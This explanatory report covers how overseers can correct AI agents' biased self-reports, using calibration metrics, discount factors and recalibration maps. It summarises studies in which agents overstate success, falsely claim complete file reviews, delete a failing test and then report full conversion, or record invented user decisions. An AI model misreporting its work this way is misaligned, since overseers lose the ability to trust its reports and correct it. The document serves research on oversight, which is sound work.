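# Correcting for known bias in AI agents' self-reports

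## Self-reports, discount factors and what a correction can change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files, and then reports how the work went. This self-report may be a probability of success, an account of progress, or just a statement that the job is done. The overseer, the person or program that receives the report, has to accept the work, check it, or have it redone. An overseer could check everything a single agent did, but when forty agents run at once, their self-reports are often most of the available evidence.

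*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case of this kind. A software engineer wants an agent to fix an error in a login service. The estimates of success she collects are 72% before any code exists, 78% midway, 92% for the finished patch, and 85% from another agent told to look for bugs. The patch fails. One failure at 85% is little evidence of overconfidence, since about one in seven such patches should fail if the estimate were accurate, but agents' estimates also run too high on average.

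An overseer who knows that a model overstates its results can adjust for this by recording the model's reports and how the work turned out, estimating how far the model overstates, and scaling down its next report. The simplest tool is a discount factor, a number by which the overseer multiplies the model's stated confidence. Alternatively, the overseer can ignore the claim and ask for evidence, such as a test run, a log or the file itself. Adjusting a report takes almost no effort, whereas evidence takes some effort every time. But adjustment uses only the information already in the report, and it relies on past outcomes that someone must have checked.

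### Calibration and discrimination

A set of self-reports can be too high overall, and it can fail to distinguish good work from bad. A correction affects these two separate faults very differently.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In the standard illustration, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out right. Discrimination is how well reports separate successes from failures, whatever their overall level. An agent that gives 60% to every task it will complete and 55% to every task it will fail discriminates perfectly, although it is badly calibrated. By contrast, a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but does not separate rainy days from dry ones.

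The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the observed success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the reports:

ECE = Σ (reports in bin ÷ all reports) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the measured value depends on the bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning understates the true error, and finds that the measured error grows as the bins get narrower. A low ECE from a few wide bins is therefore somewhat suspect.

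The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of predicting whether a model's commands to other software were correct. The best of them, which calculated confidence from the model's internal word probabilities instead of asking the model for it, reached roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

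The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) says that Brier devised it in 1950 as a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. If an agent believes its chance of success is q and reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q, so the agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

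A payment for accuracy with this property is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Under the plain absolute error |p − y|, an agent that believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. A discount factor does not reward honesty. It assumes that reports will keep meaning what they meant before, which may fail once reporters adapt to it.

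### Three recalibration maps and one example

A recalibration map is any rule that turns a stated probability into a corrected one. Three of them cover most practical cases.

The crudest correction uses a single ratio, the observed success rate divided by the mean stated confidence, as the discount factor. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) keeps separate ratios of this kind for each model and each confidence band. Guo and colleagues describe histogram binning, which uses a table to replace every report in a confidence band with that band's past success rate. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to past outcomes. It converts the stated probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. Changing b moves all the reports up or down, and changing a spreads them apart or squeezes them together.

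In a hypothetical example, Model A reports a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and succeeds on 40. It reports 70% on each of another 50 and succeeds on 20. Model B reports 95% on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 50.

Model A succeeded 60% of the time at a mean confidence of 80%, so its ratio is 0.75. Multiplying its two reports, 90% and 70%, by this ratio gives 67.5% and 52.5%. Their average is now right, but both reports are still wrong, since the true rates were 80% and 40%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call agreement of the averages "global balance" and point out that it is strictly weaker than calibration. A's higher report was 10 points too high and its lower report was 30 points too high, and no single multiplier corrects both. A factor of 0.75 also caps corrected reports at 75%, however reliable the model's best work is.

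The ratio also shows why the choice of bins matters. The ECE of A's discounted reports is zero if they all go into one wide bin, but 0.125 if each level of confidence has its own bin.

The table by bands recovers rates of 80% and 40%, each with a standard error of six or seven points because it rests on only 50 outcomes. Platt scaling, with a at about 1.33 and b at about −1.53, gives the same two rates and also corrects levels that A has not used yet. For example, a future report of 80% would become 58%. The table could not correct that report unless 80% shared a band with a level A had already used.

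For model B the maps all agree. Its corrected report is 50%, on every task.

These differences matter when the overseer decides which tasks to check. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and always finds a failure, while unknowingly accepting a failure costs 4. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below 75%. An overseer who believes the raw numbers checks only A's 70% tasks and lets 60 failures through, for a total cost of 290 units. With the single ratio, every corrected report falls below 75%, so the overseer checks all 200 tasks at a cost of 200 units, the same as if they had ignored the reports. With the band table, the overseer leaves A's better tasks unchecked and the total is 190, which is 100 less than trusting the raw reports but only 10 less than checking everything. If each accepted failure cost 3 units instead, the total with the band table would be 180, against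 200 for checking everything.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Correction can remove all of the measured calibration error in this example, but it doesn't change either model's AUROC. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on adjusting proxy measurements, gives a short proof. AUROC depends only on which of two reports is higher, and a strictly increasing map never changes that order, so the AUROC stays the same. *proxymate* concludes that when ranking is weak, the remedy is a different signal, since no adjustment of the old one will help.

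| | As reported | Single ratio | Table by band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ECE | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Model A, Brier score | 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.20 |
| Model A, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model B, ECE | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, Brier score | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both models pooled, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Measurements on real models look much the same. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the probabilities that seven models stated. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four models without special training and 1.3 to 3.1 for the three with it. No AUROC changed by more than 0.003, and presumably any change arose because separate curves were fitted to different domains and portions of the data. Fitting those curves required known outcomes from the domain being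 tested, so the gains are an upper limit on what an overseer could expect. For one of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied, Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

The rule holds only for strictly increasing maps. A map with flat stretches can merge distinct reports into ties. A band table can even reverse the order of reports. If model A had done better at 70% than at 90%, the table would have swapped the two and changed the AUROC. Such a swap may correct a real inversion or just reflect noise in a band with few reports. Isotonic regression, another method that Guo and colleagues describe, fits a table that cannot reverse the order.

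Model B has a worse problem, which no map can fix. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) states formally that a correction that takes only the stated confidence as input must give the same output for all answers that share it. B's 100 tasks all had a stated confidence of 95%, so they all get a corrected confidence of 50%. That single figure can hide large differences between tasks. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Reporting 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated and gives a Brier score of 0.25, but a reporter who could tell the easy tasks from the hard ones would score 0.09.

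They split the expected Brier score into three corresponding parts. The first is miscalibration. The second, 0.16 in this example, comes from differences between tasks that the report doesn't capture. The third is uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge of the task's features. Recalibration can reduce only the first part. To reduce the others, the overseer needs more information, such as the type of task or the result of a test, and adjusting the claim then starts to become asking for evidence.

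### Comparing reports from different models

The pooled row of the table changes even though the rows for each model do not, because pooled AUROC includes comparisons between a success from one model and a failure from another. A separate map for each model can change the outcome of those comparisons. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) distinguishes precisely between one strictly increasing map for all groups, which preserves the pooled ordering, and a different increasing map for each group, which can alter it.

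In the example, B's raw report of 95% is higher than any of A's, and the pooled AUROC is exactly 0.50. An overseer with time to check 100 of the 200 tasks, starting from the lowest raw reports, would check only A's tasks and find 40 failures. Choosing at random would find 45, sorting by each model's discounted reports 50, and sorting by the band tables 55. Discounting finds fewer failures than the band tables because the crude ratio places A's weaker tasks at 52.5%, just above B's 50%, although those weaker tasks succeed only 40% of the time.

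The damage from mixing can be large. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that ranks perfectly within every group but ranks items from different groups almost entirely by group membership. With ten groups of equal size, its pooled AUROC is 0.55. They also examined 595 pairs of uncertainty measures on 11,019 answers from one language model, and found 66 pairs in which one measure beat the other on each of four kinds of task but lost on some mixture of them. Forcing each measure's scores into the same distribution in every group removed all 66 reversals, but it can also discard real information about which group is riskier. This is a reason for an overseer comparing models to map each model's reports to its own success rates rather than to ranks within the model, because success rates preserve the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

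### Averaging does not remove a shared bias

Another natural response to unreliable reports is to collect more of them. Suppose n agents each estimate the chance that the same task succeeds. Each estimate is too high by b on average, the individual errors have spread s around that bias, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The mean squared error of the average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

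This formula assumes that bias, spread and correlation are the same for every agent. It is a special case of one that *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, takes from Ueda and Nakano. Only the last fraction shrinks as n grows.

With b = 0.3, s = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a single agent's report has an error of 0.13. Averaging reports from ten agents lowers the error to 0.112, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.11. Removing the bias from the ten reports cuts the error to 0.022. Even a single corrected report has an error of 0.04, lower than any number of uncorrected reports can achieve. The corrected figures assume that the overseer knows b. If the estimate of b is off by 0.1, the error for ten corrected reports is 0.032, still far below 0.112. Averaging would cancel biases in opposite directions, but this is unlikely to help when all the agents overstate.

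The correlation also reduces how much information a group of evaluators provides. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, converts it into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), so twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The loss is smaller in panels of language models that grade other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.39 between errors, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21, which made ten judges equivalent to 3.5, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These figures concern judgments of other models' output, and errors may be more or less correlated when agents estimate their own success.

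An average of calibrated reports is not necessarily calibrated itself, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note. Anyone who corrects each agent's reports before averaging them therefore also needs to compare past averages with outcomes.

### Claims in words

Everything so far has assumed a number. Much of what agents report comes as prose, and prose gives a discount factor nothing to multiply.

Words of likelihood are the easy case, because an overseer can assign each phrase a probability and correct that number. The right probability for a phrase, however, differs between speakers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 such phrases and applied them to language models' answers. Models often attach much less uncertainty to a word like "possible" than people do. When GPT-4o's phrases were given their human values, they distinguished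 right from wrong answers worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues therefore learned the values for each model from its record of correct answers. Rare phrases such as "faint chance" provided too little data, so the researchers drew on phrases of similar meaning. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single value, and correct a speaker by replacing one phrase with another.

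A progress claim is harder to correct with a discount factor, because "The database error is fixed" can't usefully be treated as 75% true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported such a fix after adding code to create the missing tables. But the code discarded every database instruction it received, because each one began with a comment, and the user met the same errors on restarting the server. The report was right about the edit and wrong about its effect, and discounting the whole report would have cast the same doubt on both.

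Such claims also do not repeat in the way that reports of 90% do. They range in scope from a single file to a whole system, and some hold only for the version the agent tested and lapse after the next edit. An overseer could still count how often "done" has turned out to be true for a given model and use that rate as the corrected report. This is sensible, but every finished task then gets the same number, as model B's tasks do. Some claims also cannot be counted as true or false. Of 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

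Written claims also tend to err by overstating success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of what had happened. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an overseer can mostly trust an admission of failure and should not discount it by a factor learned from claims of success.

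## Controlled tests of what agents say about their own work

In a controlled test, researchers give agents tasks whose outcomes they can check, then compare the agents' reports with those outcomes. The comparison shows an overseer how much to correct for each model's overstatement and whether the model rates its work higher when the work is better. In the tests published in 2026, agents' stated confidence usually exceeded their success rate by a wide margin. The size of the overstatement depended on the prompt and the tasks as well as on the model. Results differed on how well confidence distinguished successful work from failed work.

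### Estimates of success on coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. This agent could read files and search the code but could not run tests. The estimates are therefore a model's judgment of another copy's work, which is slightly different from an agent's account of what it has just done.

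Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the finished patch. In a third version, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
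| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score of always stating the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The estimates made after the work imply discount factors of 0.48 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.44 for Claude. But predicting the model's success rate for every task scores better than all three kinds of estimate for all three models, as the last row of the table shows. An overseer would have to learn that rate from checked outcomes, but 100 are enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points, and an error of that size adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score.

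A correction could make the agents' estimates about as accurate as the constant forecast, but probably not much more accurate. If GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.58, even the best possible recalibration would improve on the constant forecast by only about 0.004.

The AUROC values are uncertain because the samples are small and only 22 of Gemini's patches worked. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four include 0.5, so these data are compatible with both guessing and a moderately useful ranking.

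Estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better for all three models, although no single difference was significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimating agent from how hard the task is. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before any code existed, because it did not know the exact name of an option the patch would need. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

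The models' predictions were also unreliable when they agreed. Before the work began, all three predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Reports from the middle of a task

Overseers of long-running agents often want to know whether to stop a run early, so Kaddour and colleagues also asked for confidence estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of a run's steps. Mean confidence fell as the work went on, from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude, from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and from 87% to 80% to 67% for Gemini.

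Confidence fell on successful runs as well as failed ones, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the agents were becoming aware of failure. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Only Claude's drop in confidence had a statistically significant relation to the outcome, but its estimates fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the run.

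The right discount factor depends heavily on when the agent gives its estimate. Claude's factor would be 0.47 at the first checkpoint and 1.6 at the last, where its estimates were too low. An overseer who applied the end-of-task factor of 0.44 to Claude's late estimate of 17% would expect about 7% of the tasks to succeed, but 27% did.

Other tests found no such collapse in confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' mean confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks, though 31% of those tasks eventually succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen only to 65%, and expected calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34.

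*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that controlled a simulated agent in indoor scenes. At every step, the model reported which task requirements it had met, what its latest action had changed, and which requirements it would have met by the end. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without giving an error message, so the model could detect the problem only by looking at the scene. As the work went on, forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but overestimates of current progress grew substantially. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they often failed to notice when earlier progress had been undone. Even within one run, a model's forecasts of the final result may therefore need a different correction from its reports of current progress.

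### Looking for bugs compared with statistical correction

The bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates of all three models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

A prompt can make an agent more pessimistic about everything, which a recalibration map could do with almost no effort, or it can lower the agent's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which no map of the old estimates could reproduce. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how much the estimates dropped for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

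For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered the estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, making them more pessimistic but no more informative. Statistical correction worked better for this model. Applying the Platt scaling mentioned earlier to the ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt.

For the other two models, the prompt may have helped the agent tell good patches from bad. Gemini's estimates dropped by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's dropped by 8 and 16. In one example, which the paper does not tie to a model, the agent had given 85% to a one-line fix for a library catalog.

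With the bug-finding prompt, the agent estimated 25% because it had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the patch failed. With so few successes, though, neither model's difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

The ECE of 0.01 may also be too low. Kaddour and colleagues report the Platt result in one sentence and describe no separate set of tasks for testing the curve. If they fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed. Fitting a Platt curve in the usual way makes the average corrected report equal the observed success rate. When the original reports differ little between successes and failures, the curve is also nearly flat, so all the corrected reports land close to 35% and fall into one or two bins. On new tasks, the uncertainty in the success rate alone would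 typically produce an error of several percentage points. That is still far below 0.30, so the comparison probably holds for this model.

Unlike the prompt, the curve requires someone to have checked perhaps a hundred past outcomes. An overseer can also combine the two methods. For Claude, applying the curve to the bug-finding estimates would correct their level and keep any extra discrimination the prompt added.

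### Where confidence ranks outcomes, and where it does not

Not all agents are near chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on WebShop (simulated online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), REAL (copies of real websites), and versions of the first two with some instructions left vague. Each model stated its confidence after every action. The final confidence exceeded the success rate on every benchmark and with each of three prompts. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

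Part of that gap arises because Matsnev asks for the agent's confidence that its latest action moves the task forward, but compares that number with success on the whole task. An agent can be right about its last step and still fail the task.

Confidence still often ranked successes above failures well. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on WebShop and 0.85 on ALFWorld, but only 0.42 on REAL, which is worse than guessing. With a second prompt, which kept the model's earlier confidence statements in view as it worked, the AUROC on REAL rose to 0.71 and the ECE on WebShop fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Recalibration could therefore help a lot on WebShop, but the correction would have to be relearned after a change of prompt.

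The number of steps in a run sometimes predicted failure better than the model's confidence did. Failed ALFWorld runs tend to be long, and ranking GPT-5.1's runs by step count gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, higher than its final confidence gave under any of the three prompts. Results on WebShop and REAL were mixed. An overseer can read the step count from the log without asking the agent.

Self-assessment performed worst where false positives are most likely. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no research questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. For each dataset, they ran 100 analyses with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as extra irrelevant columns or a leading remark in the question. They ran another 100 after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any real relationship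 in the data. The agent still sometimes reported a strong effect in the shuffled data, either because it misread statistical significance or because it relied on the most favorable of several tests.

A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared each estimate with the share of the other runs that actually gave one. The rank correlation was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where they call the estimates "nearly uninformative". Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 regardless of the actual share. The test measures whether a conclusion is stable, not whether it is correct, and the estimates came from a second agent rather than the one that did the analysis. Still, they would have given an overseer little help in filtering out spurious findings.

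Sometimes an agent's reports hardly vary with the quality of its work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. The software raised an error when the code was faulty but usually accepted a poor business decision. The agent had evidence that its code ran, and it reported this as success at the task.

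### Claims to have read everything

Researchers can also check some written claims against a record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) does this with a test suite called OverclaimBench. Its five review jobs range from a security audit of 100 code files to planning a team's work from 519 documents. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to mislead.

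The check was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent had been shown a single line found only in that file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each incomplete run's final report with the list of unopened files. It classed 52.8% of these reports as explicitly claiming a full review and 27.5% as not mentioning the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent admitted that its review was partial. The classification seems solid, since the model judged the reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them.

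In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that were silent about a gap missed 42.0%, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. An overseer who receives such an admission still has to get the remaining work done.

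In a further experiment on six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on part of the work. With subagents, the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

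### Whether each model needs its own discount

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Chance alone does not explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are roughly 46% to 71% for Opus 5 and 89% to 99% for luna. These intervals apply to repeated runs of the same five jobs, not to new kinds of work.

An overseer cannot use these percentages as discount factors, however. They give the chance of a misleading report when the review is incomplete. The overseer has a report that mentions no gap, and wants to know the chance that the review is complete. If c is the share of reviews that are complete and m is the misleading share of the incomplete ones, that chance is

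c / (c + (1 − c)m)

assuming that agents never report a gap after opening every file. Applied to the counts from OverclaimBench, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Misleading share of incomplete reviews | Complete, if no gap reported: no instruction on subagents | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 52% | 77% | 95% |
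| Claude Fable 5 | 75% | 54% | 54% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 96% | 23% | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 20% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95% | 42% | 54% | 76% |

The models differ, so treating them alike would waste information. With no instruction on subagents, a report from Fable 5 that mentioned no gap was more than twice as likely to be true as one from terra. Ranking the models by the reliability of such reports gives a different order from ranking them by misleading share. GPT-5.6-sol almost never admitted a gap, but its reports were more reliable than Sonnet 5's because it finished the job more often.

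The prompt affected the accuracy of these reports about as much as the model did. For Opus 5, the chance that such a report was true was 52% under the first prompt, 77% under the second, and 95% under the third, which required subagents. Opus 5 used no subagents under the first two prompts. The main difference between those two was that the second included an instruction to do all the work itself, and with that instruction Opus 5 opened every file in 72 runs out of 100 instead of 39. An overseer who had learned a correction factor of 0.52 for Opus 5 and later began to require subagents would discount its reports by about half when they were nearly always true.

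Even the choice of hosting provider can change how many defects a model misses. Smyth and colleagues ran the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two providers, and it missed 61% of the planted defects on one and 42% on the other. These results support using a separate correction for each model only if the overseer also keeps the prompt, the tools and the type of task fixed, or learns a new correction when they change.

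### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Kaddour and colleagues studied GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Matsnev studied GPT-5.1, all of which are now several releases old. The models in OverclaimBench are more recent, but most of the leading ones also have successors. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents' practical abilities, found GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to be the strongest of eight agents.

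Newer models can be much more capable than their predecessors. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test, Opus 5.5 completed 74% of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 51%. If success rates rise and stated confidence stays the same, overconfidence shrinks, so discount factors measured on older models are probably too harsh for newer ones on the same tasks.

Agents were still overconfident in later tests. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) found the problem widespread. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on long, specialized tasks on average. Both the average error and its spread dropped sharply when agents were given more information about the task, especially the protocol, which is another sign that the bias depends partly on the setup.

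The direction of the error also depends on what the agent is estimating. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how long a task would take them. Their forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate. An overseer who lengthened agents' time estimates, assuming that agents are always optimistic, would make the estimates less accurate.

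### How the choice of tasks shapes the measured bias

Overconfidence is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate, and the success rate depends largely on how hard the benchmark's designers make the tasks. They usually make them hard on purpose, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is better. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, leading models solved only 23% to 44% of SWE-bench Pro. Smyth and colleagues made their review jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying the rates they measured to all agent work.

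A single model's success rate can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on one coding benchmark, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, and 6.3% on the hardest part of another, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. If it had stated 80% confidence on every task in both, its measured overconfidence would have been 10 percentage points on the first and about 74 on the second.

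Matsnev's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. With one of the prompts, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp succeeded on 71% of ALFWorld tasks, 8% of WebShop tasks and 2% of REAL tasks. Its expected calibration error, calculated from the average confidence over each run, was 0.09, 0.60 and 0.80 respectively. Those figures imply that its average confidence was roughly 70% to 80% on all three benchmarks. The model's stated confidence hardly changed, so almost all of the difference in measured bias came from task difficulty.

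A discount factor learned on a hard benchmark can make self-reports less accurate in everyday work. Suppose a model's reported confidence is 75% on benchmark tasks and it succeeds on 30% of them, which gives a factor of 0.4. If its reported confidence is 80% on routine jobs and it completes 90% of them, applying the factor lowers the report to 32%. The raw report was 10 points too low, and the corrected one is 58 points too low.

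Benchmarks can also record the wrong outcome. Cognition, which sells coding agents and built FrontierCode as an alternative, argues that SWE-bench Pro tests only whether code functions and is prone to misclassifying solutions. If its tests reject some patches that work, the true success rates in Kaddour and colleagues' study are higher than 35%, 22% and 27%, and the overconfidence is smaller. If they accept patches that a careful maintainer would refuse, the overconfidence is larger. Mislabeling in either direction would also tend to pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5.

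Rates from ordinary use depend just as much on what researchers count. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions, while *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions.

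## Records of real sessions compared with agents' reports

Unlike benchmarks, which use tasks that researchers chose, records of ordinary use show how agents report on the work people give them. Usually nobody has established whether that work succeeded, so researchers compare the agent's account with the log of what it did.

### Misrepresented success in everyday coding

The figure of about 2% comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research organization Transluce published in August 2026. The paper's 8,600 sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The rate of severe cases was 1.8% in 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, 0.1% in 3,627 Transluce sessions, and about 1.1% overall.

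Transluce looked for cases where an agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the record supports, which Transluce calls overselling. An agent oversells if it makes a claim that the record contradicts or presents something it never checked as verified. It doesn't count as overselling if the agent admits the specific gap, but a general invitation to report problems isn't enough.

In one session, an agent was converting a set of tests to a new format and deleted one that kept failing. It wrote "There's one test that I removed" in its private reasoning. Just after that, it wrote a summary that said "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark and listed 16 converted tests from the same file. The agent had already recorded the deletion, so this was not overconfidence.

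Transluce rated a case as severe only if the behavior was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production. One agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login the agent could not get past. Transluce counted this as overselling but not as severe, because the user could see the menu at a glance. In one severe case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got only empty replies, and recorded a specific decision by the user for each question.

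Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against these written criteria. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it, so this step could only lower the count. The judge was also told not to call honest mistakes severe, and Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements because finding an omission requires checking the whole record. The 1.8% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

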